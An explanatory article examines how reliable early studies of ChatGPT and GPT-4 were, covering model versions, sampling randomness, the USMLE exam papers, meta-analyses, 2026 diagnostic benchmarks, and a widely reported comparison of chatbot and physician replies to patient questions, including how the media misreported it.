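# The quality of the evidence in early studies of ChatGPT and GPT-4

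## What a chatbot test involved in 2023

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a user types. The American company OpenAI released it free to the public on 30 November 2022. Over the next year, researchers in medicine, law and the sciences tested it on questions from their own fields and published thousands of papers on the results. Some tested GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI added in March 2023. Many readers took these early studies, some of which were published long after the testing, as evidence about artificial intelligence in general. In the basic test, a researcher typed in questions, judged the replies and reported the share that were right. The meaning of that share depends on details that are easy to overlook, beginning with which model produced the replies.

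### Models, products and snapshots

At launch, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as fine-tuned from a model in its GPT-3.5 series, meaning that engineers had taken a model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further for conversation. A model is the trained system, such as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. ChatGPT is a product, a service built on a model, and OpenAI could change the model without changing the product's name. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list changes to the model on 15 December 2022 and on 9 January, 30 January and 13 February 2023. A line at the bottom of the screen, such as "ChatGPT Dec 15 Version", identified the current version. A paper that describes the system tested only as "ChatGPT, January 2023" could refer to any of three versions.

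On 1 March 2023 OpenAI introduced a second way to use the model, an API (application programming interface), which lets a researcher's own program send requests to it. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, named the model gpt-3.5-turbo and described it as the same one that ran in ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. According to the launch post, *GPT-4*, paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it immediately, up to a cap, while API users had to join a waiting list.

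The API also offered snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of a model that researchers can name and query again until OpenAI withdraws them. The name gpt-4 pointed to whichever version OpenAI currently recommended, while gpt-4-0314 always meant the version of 14 March. OpenAI offered both because a new version might do worse on some tasks even when most of its measurements had improved, as the company conceded in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). In the same post, OpenAI announced that programs using the undated names would switch automatically to new versions on 27 June 2023, so a study that queried "gpt-4" from early June to mid-July tested two models under one name.

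| Date | Release | Dated snapshots | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, on GPT-3.5, web page only | none | – |
| 1 March 2023 | API for ChatGPT's model | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | 13 September 2024 |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |
| 13 June 2023 | Updated versions of both models | gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 13 September 2024 |
| | | gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
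| 6 November 2023 | Further updates | gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | 28 September 2026 |
| | | gpt-4-1106-preview | during 2026 |

The shutdown dates come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's running list of retired models. By November 2026, no 2023 chat model was still listed as awaiting shutdown. Without a special arrangement with OpenAI, nobody can now rerun a first-wave test on the model it used.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

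A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which is six tokens. During its main training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. For ChatGPT, OpenAI then had people write sample conversations and rank alternative replies, and trained the model to favor the kinds of replies they preferred.

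*A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Kalyan, 2023) explains that the model responds to a question by assigning every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. This procedure does not look the answer up in a reference work. OpenAI's launch post warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers.

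The picking step is where chance comes in. The software normally draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest candidates. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the probability of drawing it is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

Suppose a model is choosing between options A and B on a multiple-choice question, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 it answers A about 73% of the time. At 0.5 it answers A 88% of the time, and at 2 only 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of A answers approaches 100%. A researcher who asks once at temperature 1 and sees B has learned little about which answer the model is more likely to give.

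A temperature of zero should make the replies identical, but small rounding differences in the hardware can change the choice of one token and, with it, everything that follows, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured the variation by sending each of 829 programming problems to the API five times. At the default temperature of 1, between 48% and 76% of the problems, depending on the collection, had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. In HumanEval, the most widely used collection, for about 40% of the problems one program passed every test and another failed every test. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation but did not eliminate it. Code is especially sensitive to variation because one wrong character can break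 a program, but exam answers vary as well.

### The web page and the API

Researchers in 2023 could control most aspects of a test only through the API. They could write a short program to specify a model snapshot, set the temperature, send each question a hundred times and save every reply. In November 2023 OpenAI added a "seed" setting that made outputs mostly repeatable, though at first only for that month's two new snapshots (OpenAI, 2023).

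The web page did not let users set the temperature or choose a model snapshot. Earlier messages in a conversation also affected later answers, so fifty questions typed into one chat were not fifty separate tests. OpenAI also kept adding features for subscribers. Web browsing arrived in May 2023, went offline on 3 July and returned in late September. From July, users could save custom instructions that applied to all their chats. Two people typing the same question into ChatGPT that summer might have been using quite different systems.

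Message limits also discouraged researchers from repeating questions. Even after OpenAI doubled the GPT-4 allowance in July 2023, users could send only 40 messages every three hours, according to the company's release notes. At that rate, asking 335 questions five times each would take about five days around the clock.

The ChatGPT web page was still the right place to test for some purposes, because patients and students used it and an API result at temperature zero does not show exactly what they saw. For readers to interpret a web test later, the study had to report the date and version label and use a fresh chat for each question.

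### A typical paper, step by step

The first step is choosing the questions, and their number matters more than many of these papers allowed for. A score of 60% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way on 49 questions, and about 5 on 335. The source also matters. If the questions or their answers were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 launch post that the training data had included a minority of the exam problems used to test the model, though the company believed its results were representative. Outside researchers could not inspect the training data, and many took questions from places where contamination was likely. *ChatGPT Knowledge Evaluation in Basic and Clinical Medical Sciences*, for instance, drew on textbooks and university exam collections.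 Since GPT-4's knowledge mostly stopped at September 2021, questions first published after that date gave some protection.

Researchers then had to choose a model, and this choice alone can decide whether a chatbot passes an exam. In *Assessing the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, researchers gave both models the 2023 Japanese nursing examination, leaving out one question that needed an image. GPT-3.5 failed with 59.9% of its answers correct, while GPT-4 passed with 79.7%. A team that had tested only the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, would have reported that the chatbot could not pass.

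Researchers then entered the questions into the chatbot. For *ChatGPT's quiz skills in different otolaryngology subspecialties*, two researchers typed 2,576 practice questions on ear, nose and throat medicine into the web page over three days in May 2023, entering each question once. They reported the version and their prompts, the text given to the model along with each question. Many teams reported less. The wording of a question can change the score. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.0 Responses on Hyperlipidemia for Patient Education*, GPT-3.5 was correct more often when the researchers phrased their questions at a physician's level, while GPT-4's accuracy did not depend on the phrasing.

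Asking a chatbot several hundred questions once gives a fair estimate of its average score but is poor evidence about any particular question, and asking thirty questions once is poor evidence about both. The evidence comes from several teams that repeated their questions. *Accuracy and Repeatability of ChatGPT Based on a Set of Multiple-Choice Questions* put the same 30 questions on hearing tests to ChatGPT 20 times, and GPT-3.5's score ranged from 40% to 60%. With 335 questions on radiation and cancer biology, *Performance of large language models* found GPT-3.5's total almost constant over five runs, at 60% to 62%, although only 67% to 79% of its answers stayed the same from one run to the next. Gains on some questions offset losses on others. GPT-4 was steadier but showed the same pattern. In *ChatGPT's Response Consistency* it scored between 84.9% and 86.4% in each of three rounds of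 450 medical questions, and answered 77.8% of them correctly all three times. Recent models still vary a little. *Performance of deepseek-R1 and ChatGPT-5.4 thinking* reports strong but incomplete agreement across three sittings of a laboratory-medicine exam.

Grading requires a reference standard, the source used to decide whether an answer is right. For multiple-choice questions this is the answer key, although the scoring rule also matters. On questions with several correct options, the ear, nose and throat team gave credit only if the chatbot classified all four options correctly. Free-text answers are harder to grade. In *Is ChatGPT accurate and reliable in answering questions*, two head and neck surgeons graded the replies with their own opinion as the reference standard, and the top grade meant that a surgeon would have nothing to add.

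The result of a small study can depend on who rates the answers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Health*, two raters scored answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 11 questions about vaccination myths. One rater gave GPT-3.5 the top mark in 12 of 33 scores and GPT-4 in 23 of 33, a statistically significant difference. The other gave the top mark in 18 and 22, which was not significant. With only the first rater, the paper would have had a clear finding that GPT-4 was better. The raters' agreement was 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.30 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

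Graders may also mark an answer up or down because they know whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Blinding guards against this by withholding that information. Some early teams took related precautions. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Differential-Diagnosis Lists Generated by Generative Pretrained Transformer 3 Chatbot*, a researcher who did not know the correct diagnoses entered the cases in random order on 5 January 2023, clearing the chat each time, and a colleague assessed the results. The paper also gives the exact version, but it calls the system "ChatGPT-3", and no product had that name.

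The final percentage needs a comparator, which can be people, a tool or another model. In *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, GPT-3.5 answered 57.1% of 49 exam questions correctly on the first prompt, against 60.2% for medical students. After a second prompt it reached 81.6%. GPT-3.5 was therefore about level with the students or well ahead of them, depending on which prompt counted. Twelve wrong answers became right on the second prompt and no right answer became wrong, so the higher score seems to come from having another try. A fair comparison would give the students a second try too.

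In the conclusion, the last step, researchers often turned a result about one version, one set of questions and one way of asking into a statement about "ChatGPT" or "AI". Generalizing in this way requires additional evidence, and how much depends on what they want to claim.

### Five kinds of claim

OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT, for example, compares two models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier model, answered as if the visit had happened and described how excited Columbus was. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506.

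A single transcript may be enough to show that a model can do something, or can get something wrong, at least once. The exchange shows that InstructGPT could accept an absurd premise and that ChatGPT could reject one. Readers need the exact prompt and version, and for an impressive success they also need some assurance that the user did not supply the answer and that the model had not memorised it. A failed attempt does not show that a model is unable to do the task. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT might say it did not know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rewording.

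Measuring *how often* ChatGPT corrects false premises requires a representative sample of questions from a stated population, enough questions to keep the margin of error tolerable, repeated runs, and a reference standard that other people could apply. Ten questions that the author happened to find interesting are not adequate, because people tend to remember and publish the striking ones.

A researcher who claims that a chatbot *beats a comparator*, such as doctors, law students or an older model, needs all of this for both sides. Both must answer the same questions under conditions that favour neither, and where grading involves judgement, the graders should not know which side wrote each answer. The comparator must also be sensible, because doctors writing quick replies between appointments are a different benchmark from doctors who know that someone will grade their work.

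To show that a chatbot is improving or deteriorating, researchers need to test two identified versions with the same questions, settings and grading. They also need to repeat the runs, because scores vary by chance. GPT-3.5's scores on the 30 hearing questions differed by as much as 20 points between runs, so two single runs a month apart could have suggested a large decline or improvement when the model had not changed. Drift, a change in how a product behaves under the same name, does occur, and OpenAI's notes document the updates that can cause it. But a researcher can show drift only by measuring a difference larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

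The hardest claim to support is that a chatbot changes outcomes for its users, for example that patients make better decisions or that lawyers finish their work faster with no more mistakes. Testing this requires studying people. Researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without the chatbot, then measure what they do. Exam scores cannot replace such a trial, because a user may ask the wrong question, ignore a good answer or trust a bad one. These trials cost far more than typing questions into a chatbot, and they normally need ethical approval. The textbook-question study reported that it had needed none because it had no human participants.

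## ChatGPT and the US medical licensing exam

Doctors who want to practise in the United States must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts. Students usually take Step 1, on basic science, after two years of medical school, and Step 2 CK (Clinical Knowledge), on diagnosis and treatment, in their fourth year. Step 3 comes after at least six months of hospital training. In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, a team from AnsibleHealth, an online clinic for chronic lung disease, posted a preprint about the chatbot's performance on all three parts, listing ChatGPT as an author. The journal version, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023), followed in February and reported that ChatGPT had performed "at or near the passing threshold for all three exams".

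### How the test worked

The team started from 376 sample questions that the exam's official website released in June 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended. They also searched Google for a random selection of the questions and found no trace of them from before 2022. ChatGPT was therefore unlikely to have seen the questions in training, but a spot check cannot support the paper's statement that it was "guaranteed" not to have seen any of them.

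ChatGPT could read only text, so the team removed questions with images, which left 350. (The paper's counts for the three steps add up to 343. Its percentages fit 109 questions for Step 2 CK, not the printed 102.) Eight people then entered each question in three formats, opening a new chat every time. The first format was open-ended, with the answer options removed. The second was the original multiple-choice question. The third added a request to explain the reasoning for each option.

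Two physicians graded every reply independently, and a third settled 21 disagreements. Agreement between the first two, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.74 to 0.81 for open-ended replies and above 0.9 for multiple choice. This procedure was more careful than many later ones, but the paper gives neither the version of ChatGPT nor the dates of the test.

### The replies that were neither right nor wrong

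The graders could mark a reply as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate. Kung and colleagues calculated every score twice, with and without the indeterminate replies in the total. The pass mark varies from year to year but is about 60% of the questions. Scores that reach it are in bold.

| Format | Indeterminate replies | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Left out | **75.0%** | **61.5%** | **68.8%** |
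| | Kept in | 45.4% | 54.1% | **61.5%** |
| Multiple choice | Left out | 55.8% | 59.1% | **61.3%** |
| | Kept in | 36.1% | 56.9% | 55.7% |
| Multiple choice with reasons | Left out | **64.5%** | 52.4% | **65.2%** |
| | Kept in | 41.2% | 49.5% | 59.8% |

Six of the nine scores reached 60% when indeterminate replies were excluded, but only one did when they were included. In the original multiple-choice format that candidates see, ChatGPT passed only Step 3, and only when indeterminate replies were excluded.

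The second method is the right one for deciding whether ChatGPT passed, because candidates get no credit for a question they don't clearly answer. The first method measures how often ChatGPT was right when it gave a clear answer. That score is useful for judging it as a study aid, but the 60% pass mark does not apply to that score.

How indeterminate replies are counted matters most on Step 1. The percentages imply that, in the original format, ChatGPT answered 43 of the 119 questions correctly, 34 incorrectly and 42 indeterminately. To pass, it would have needed to get 29 of those 42 (69%) right, but it was right on 56% of the questions it did answer.

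The scores are also less precise than the paper suggests. According to its power calculation, the smallest difference that 350 questions can detect is 2.5 percentage points. This assumes that the standard deviation, the typical spread around the average, is about 20 points. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard deviation near a 60% score is 49 points, and the margin of error on 119 questions is about 9 points either way.

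Kung and colleagues also argued that ChatGPT could help to teach medicine. Their graders found at least one "significant insight" (new, non-obvious and valid) in 88.9% of replies, but they did not grade textbook explanations for comparison. When the questions asked for reasons, ChatGPT's explanation agreed with its chosen answer in 99.1% of accurate replies and 85.1% of inaccurate ones. Kung and colleagues treated this agreement as a sign of sound reasoning. However, a student who does not already know the answer will find a wrong one harder to catch when the explanation is consistent with it.

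### Other questions and a newer model

One day before that paper appeared in its journal, a team mainly from Yale published a similar test with different questions. In *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023) tested the ChatGPT version of 15 December 2022. They used official questions from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which helps to run the exam, plus 100 questions for each of Steps 1 and 2 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank.

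On the official questions, ChatGPT scored 64.4% for Step 1 and 57.8% for Step 2. On the AMBOSS questions, it scored 44% and 42%. The team marked every reply as correct or incorrect, so no exclusions raised these scores. But the paper's conclusion that ChatGPT had reached the passing level of a third-year medical student rests on the best of the four results. That result came from 87 questions and has a margin of error of about 10 points. On the AMBOSS Step 1 questions, ChatGPT ranked at the 30th percentile of AMBOSS users, getting 9 of the 14 easiest questions right and none of the 9 hardest. With the hints that AMBOSS offers to struggling students, it rose to the 66th percentile.

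In March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, a third team tested the model alongside GPT-3.5 in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023). Four of the five authors worked at Microsoft and the fifth at OpenAI. They used the same official set of 376 sample questions, plus 2,173 self-assessment questions bought from the NBME.

Their method made indeterminate replies practically impossible. They used the API to add 25 to the raw score of each valid answer letter before the software picked a token. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies the odds of a valid letter relative to any token that isn't a valid answer by about 72 billion, without changing how the valid letters rank among themselves.

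GPT-4 answered 84% of both the sample questions and the larger set correctly with no examples in the prompt, and 87% with five solved questions included. (These figures follow the paper's tables. Its introduction gives the higher scores as the results without examples.) GPT-3.5, without examples, scored 56.9% on the sample questions and 49.1% on the larger set.

The GPT-3.5 result is the best available check on the earlier claim, although Kung and colleagues may have tested a different version. When the model had to choose a letter, it scored slightly below 60% on their questions and well below that on the larger set. Its performance on their questions could fairly be called "near" passing, but not "at" passing. Later papers repeated the claim without its condition. The introduction to *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions* gives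 the "at, or near" result without mentioning the indeterminate replies, and *Advancements in AI Medical Education*, from December 2024, also omits the word "near".

A finding by Nori and colleagues may also partly explain the indeterminate replies. They counted 49 questions in the sample set that refer to a picture, chart or other media, whereas the earlier team had removed only 26. The percentages in the two papers fit 119 Step 1 questions both before and after that removal, so the earlier team apparently removed none from Step 1. If some of the Step 1 questions needed a picture, ChatGPT had no clear basis for answering them.

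To look for memorised questions, the Microsoft team prompted GPT-4 to reproduce test items and measured how closely its output matched the originals. The match was 99% for 17% of the items they tried from SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading-comprehension questions. No exam question reached 50%. The team acknowledged that this method can reveal memorisation but cannot rule it out. They also pointed out that their exam material was behind a paywall. This was not true of the sample questions, which anyone could download, but GPT-4 did just as well on the set that the team had to buy, so memorised public questions probably contributed little to its score.

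GPT-4's probabilities were also more reliable than GPT-3.5's. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

### Forty-five studies of licensing exams

By early 2024, researchers had repeated the experiment with medical licensing exams from 17 countries and regions. *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2024) combined 45 of these studies. The pooled accuracy was 58% for GPT-3.5 (95% confidence interval 53% to 63%) and 81% for GPT-4 (78% to 84%). GPT-3.5 did better than medical students in 4 of 14 comparisons, and GPT-4 in 13 of 17.

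According to the abstract, GPT-4 passed in 26 of 29 cases. In the results section, however, 17 of those studies reported a pass and another 9 reported a "satisfactory" performance. GPT-4 still did clearly better than GPT-3.5, for which only 6 of 26 studies reported a pass and 4 more reported a satisfactory performance.

These averages are a poor guide to any single exam, because more than 90% of the variation between the studies reflected real differences between them, not chance. GPT-4 scored only 52% on a Korean exam that included traditional medicine, and rewritten prompts raised that to 66%. Across all the studies, GPT-3.5 averaged 68% in those that gave it introductory instructions and 54% in those that did not. The two groups also used different exams, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap. In two other studies, researchers gave ChatGPT a second try that exam candidates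 do not get, asking it to check the answers it had got wrong. It corrected as many as 84% of them in one study and 88.9% in the other.

More than half of the 45 studies did not give exact test dates, and more than half did not say whether they opened a new chat for each question. Liu and colleagues mostly rated such gaps as an "unclear" rather than a high risk of bias. In the two best-known American papers, Kung and colleagues opened a new chat for every question but left out the dates, while Gilson and colleagues gave the exact version but did not report how they divided the questions between chats. Accuracy did not differ significantly between studies with clear timing and the rest, so the missing dates probably did not distort the pooled figures much. However, they make it hard to tell which version produced an individual result.

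### From an exam score to clinical ability

The exam result encouraged clinicians at AnsibleHealth to start using ChatGPT in their work. They asked it for help with appeal letters to insurers, plain-language versions of radiology reports, and ideas when a case puzzled them.

Exam scores are worth taking seriously. Professionals write the questions, most answers can be marked right or wrong from a key, and the pass mark is based on long experience with human candidates. Different teams can also use the same questions to compare models. On the official Step 1 questions in the test by Gilson and colleagues, GPT-3 scored 25%, its successor InstructGPT 52% and ChatGPT 64%, so scores rose in the order OpenAI had developed the models. A low score is also informative, because a model that lacks basic medical knowledge is unlikely to diagnose patients well.

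A high score is weaker evidence of medical competence in a chatbot than in a person. Candidates for Step 3 have already spent years examining patients under supervision, so the exam does not need to test everything a doctor does. A chatbot has had no such training. The questions also provide the relevant findings and a list of possible answers, one of which is correct. With a real patient, the doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when there is enough evidence to stop. Step 3 does include 13 computer simulations in which candidates manage a patient over time, but none of the scores above cover them.

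GPT-4 could not see images when it was tested, but it correctly answered between 68% and 80% of the questions that referred to them. This shows how often the text and answer options are enough to find the right answer. One question described a man with ten years of heartburn and included a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 picked the right cause from his history and the list of options. This approach works in an exam, but a doctor who ignored the photograph could miss a complication.

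Removing the multiple-choice options does not always lower scores. Of the four studies in the meta-analysis that made the comparison, two found significantly lower scores on open-ended questions, one found slightly higher scores, and the fourth used only ten short questions, with every answer earning top marks. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that newer leading models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the conditions that a doctor should consider first, as reported in HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026).

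### Diagnosis in 2026

Researchers have since tested models on tasks much closer to clinical work. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, April 2026) compared physicians with o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model did better than the physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

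Six months later, Microsoft presented a test that withholds information at the start. It appeared in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) and an accompanying paper in *Science*, whose first author, Harsha Nori, had led the GPT-4 exam study. The system tested, MAI-DxO, directs a language model through a case. As Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, the system starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A second program, the gatekeeper, has the full case record and answers each request, inventing a realistic result if the record does not contain one. A third program compares the final diagnosis with the true one on a five-point scale, where 4 and 5 count as correct. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests.

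EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A cheaper configuration scored 81% on the difficult cases.

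The emergency cases matter because the journal cases have two limitations. The journal publishes cases because they are unusual, so the physicians' 36% accuracy on them is a poor guide to how often doctors are right in everyday practice. The journal cases are also in print, which makes contamination possible, whereas the emergency cases come from hospital records that researchers need permission to use. MAI-DxO had a large lead over the physicians on both sets, but the physicians worked alone, and the study did not compare the system with teams of specialists.

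Some early conclusions about GPT-3.5 look too generous in light of these results. It had not reached the pass mark on the full set of sample questions, and its best score on one short set did not show that it matched a third-year student. The evidence was also too limited to support using it for ideas about puzzling cases.

The same papers were too cautious about later models. Kung and colleagues expected further improvement, but they attributed the low Step 1 score to the difficulty people have with the material and concluded that "AI ability becomes yoked to human ability". They suggested combining ChatGPT with a specialised medical model, but within weeks of publication GPT-4 scored 81% on the Step 1 sample questions without any medical specialisation. MAI-DxO has now scored more than twice as high as physicians on difficult cases. Liu and colleagues judged in 2024 that GPT-4 was not accurate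 enough for medical education. That was reasonable for a model that got about one question in five wrong, but it does not apply to the systems of 2026.

None of these studies measured whether patients fared better. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston plan a study in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft has not given a start date.

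## Chatbot answers to patients compared with doctors' answers

Patients increasingly write to their doctors with questions, and many doctors answer them after hours. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, a team led by John Ayers of the University of California San Diego tested whether a chatbot could help. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak et al., 2023), health professionals read two replies to the same question, one from a doctor and one from ChatGPT, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of evaluations. *JAMA Internal Medicine* published the paper on 28 April 2023, and within days the news media were presenting it as evidence that ChatGPT gave better advice than doctors.

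### How the comparison worked

Privacy rules kept the team from giving ChatGPT messages from real medical records, so they used r/AskDocs, a public Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions and moderators check the credentials of those who say they are doctors. The team randomly selected 195 exchanges from October 2022, each consisting of a question and a physician's first reply. On 22 and 23 December, they entered each question in full into a new session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

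Three health professionals from a group of five judged each pair of replies. The researchers first cut phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", then showed the replies in random order, labelled only "response 1" and "response 2". The judges chose the better reply, then rated both for quality of information and for empathy on five-point scales.

| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 52 words | 211 words |
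| Average quality score | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Quality good or very good | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Quality below acceptable | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Average empathy score | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |

Much of this design was good. Real people had asked the questions, the researchers drew them at random and so could not pick favourable ones, and they tried to keep the raters from knowing who had written each reply. Chance cannot explain the result. Even if the three raters had always agreed, so that the 585 evaluations counted as only 195, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

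### What the ratings could not settle

All five raters were authors of the paper, so they knew what it was testing. To keep this from influencing their ratings, they were blinded to whether a doctor or the chatbot had written each reply. But James Davenport, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, thought that the length and style of the replies "surely made it obvious in practice" which was which. His comment is in *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, which the Science Media Centre compiled for journalists the day the study was published.

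Later studies suggest that readers can sometimes tell whether a reply came from a chatbot. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which lay people identified the source of a reply about 65% and 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Clinicians who compared two replies side by side, one of them four times as long, had more clues to the source.

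Length may also have influenced the raters directly. Ayers and colleagues checked this by looking only at the longer physician replies. ChatGPT's share of preferences fell to 71.4% against the longer half and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. They concluded that ChatGPT led even against the longest replies. But a physician's reply needed only about 62 words to be in the longest quarter, while three-quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. Even the longest physician replies were therefore probably much shorter, on average, than ChatGPT's, so the study cannot show how much of the lead would remain at equal length.

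The raters did not check accuracy separately but were supposed to consider it as part of quality. The paper's examples show that this tied their preferences only loosely to accuracy. One person had hit their head on a metal bar. The raters gave the physician's list of warning signs a higher quality score than ChatGPT's reply (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred ChatGPT's reply, which scored twice as high on empathy. Another person had swallowed a toothpick, and ChatGPT replied that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed through. Davenport considered the physician's answer more accurate, but all three raters again preferred ChatGPT's.

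The physicians were also an odd comparison group, because they were volunteers writing brief public replies to strangers, with no medical record and no prospect of seeing the patient. In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter to the journal, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi (2023) pointed out that the doctors wrote in the style of a social network while ChatGPT used its normal conversational tone. They suggested that telling ChatGPT to write like a Reddit user would have made the comparison fairer. Nello Cristianini, an AI researcher at Bath, thought the test was fair in one respect, since neither side knew anything about the patient beyond the post. He added that answering written questions in writing is a chatbot's normal task but only a small part of a doctor's work.

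Ayers and colleagues had listed most of these problems as limitations, including the forum setting, the use of co-authors as raters, the untested rating scales, the possible effect of length on empathy scores, the lack of a separate accuracy check and the absence of patients as judges. They proposed that chatbots draft replies for clinicians to edit, and they called for randomised trials. However, in the university's press release, the Qualcomm Institute's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, team members said that the forum exchanges resembled those in their own clinical work. Three of the paper's authors also published a reply to letters in the journal that autumn.

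### How the finding changed in the retelling

The press release went further than the paper. It said the study asked whether ChatGPT could respond "accurately" to patients, although the raters had not assessed accuracy separately. It also quoted a co-author praising the chatbot's "nuanced and accurate information". Fox News' headline, *ChatGPT found to give better medical advice than real doctors* (2023), then presented the raters' preference for ChatGPT's replies as a finding about the quality of medical advice.

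Other outlets got the judges or the numbers wrong. Newser's *In ChatGPT vs. Actual Doctors, an 'Unexpected' Result* (2023) reported that patients had rated the answers. Business Insider's *ChatGPT is more empathetic than real doctors, experts say* (2023) reported that 78.6% of medical experts preferred ChatGPT, but the figure is a share of 585 judgements by five people. TechTarget wrote that chatbots were "almost 10 times more empathetic" than clinicians. The study's ratio of 9.8 compares how many replies from each reached the top two empathy grades, while the average empathy scores were 3.65 for ChatGPT and 2.15 for doctors.

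Doctors' own publications also contained mistakes. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises research for clinicians, reported that the chatbot's replies averaged 180 words, but that was the average length of the patients' questions. The bioethicist John Lantos, in *Empathy in the Age of AI*, wrongly describes the study as one in which patients rated answers to their own medical questions. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a 2026 review, credits the study with a "rigorous design" that included blinded evaluators and a large sample. That description leaves out the fact that the evaluators were coauthors of the paper.

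Some accounts were careful. *Can AI answer medical questions better than your doctor?* (Harvard Health, March 2024) explained the problems with length, blinding and accuracy. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (November 2026) correctly described the 78.6% as a share of evaluations by health professionals and mentioned the difference in length.

### Other judges and other doctors

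The empathy result has held up well, including when patients were the judges. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster et al., 2024), 64 patients rated answers to 100 questions from a German medical website without knowing who had written them. GPT-4's answers averaged 4.18 out of 5 for empathy, and the physicians' averaged 2.70. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies, estimates a 73% chance that people will see a ChatGPT reply as more empathetic than a practitioner's. However, all the studies used text, and many relied on raters who were not the patients concerned.

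Readers' beliefs about who wrote a reply also affect their ratings. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large group of online participants and again found higher ratings for the chatbot. But participants rated replies as more empathetic when they thought a physician had written them, regardless of who had. Chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician scored highest. A hospital that tells patients about its chatbot may therefore see a smaller benefit than the blinded studies imply.

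Quality results depend much more on the questions and the doctors. Hu and colleagues describe a dermatology study that used 31 messages from patients' records and the replies physicians had sent at work. Physicians and other readers mostly preferred the physicians' replies to GPT-3.5's. But in a primary care study, GPT-4's drafts matched clinicians' real replies in information quality.

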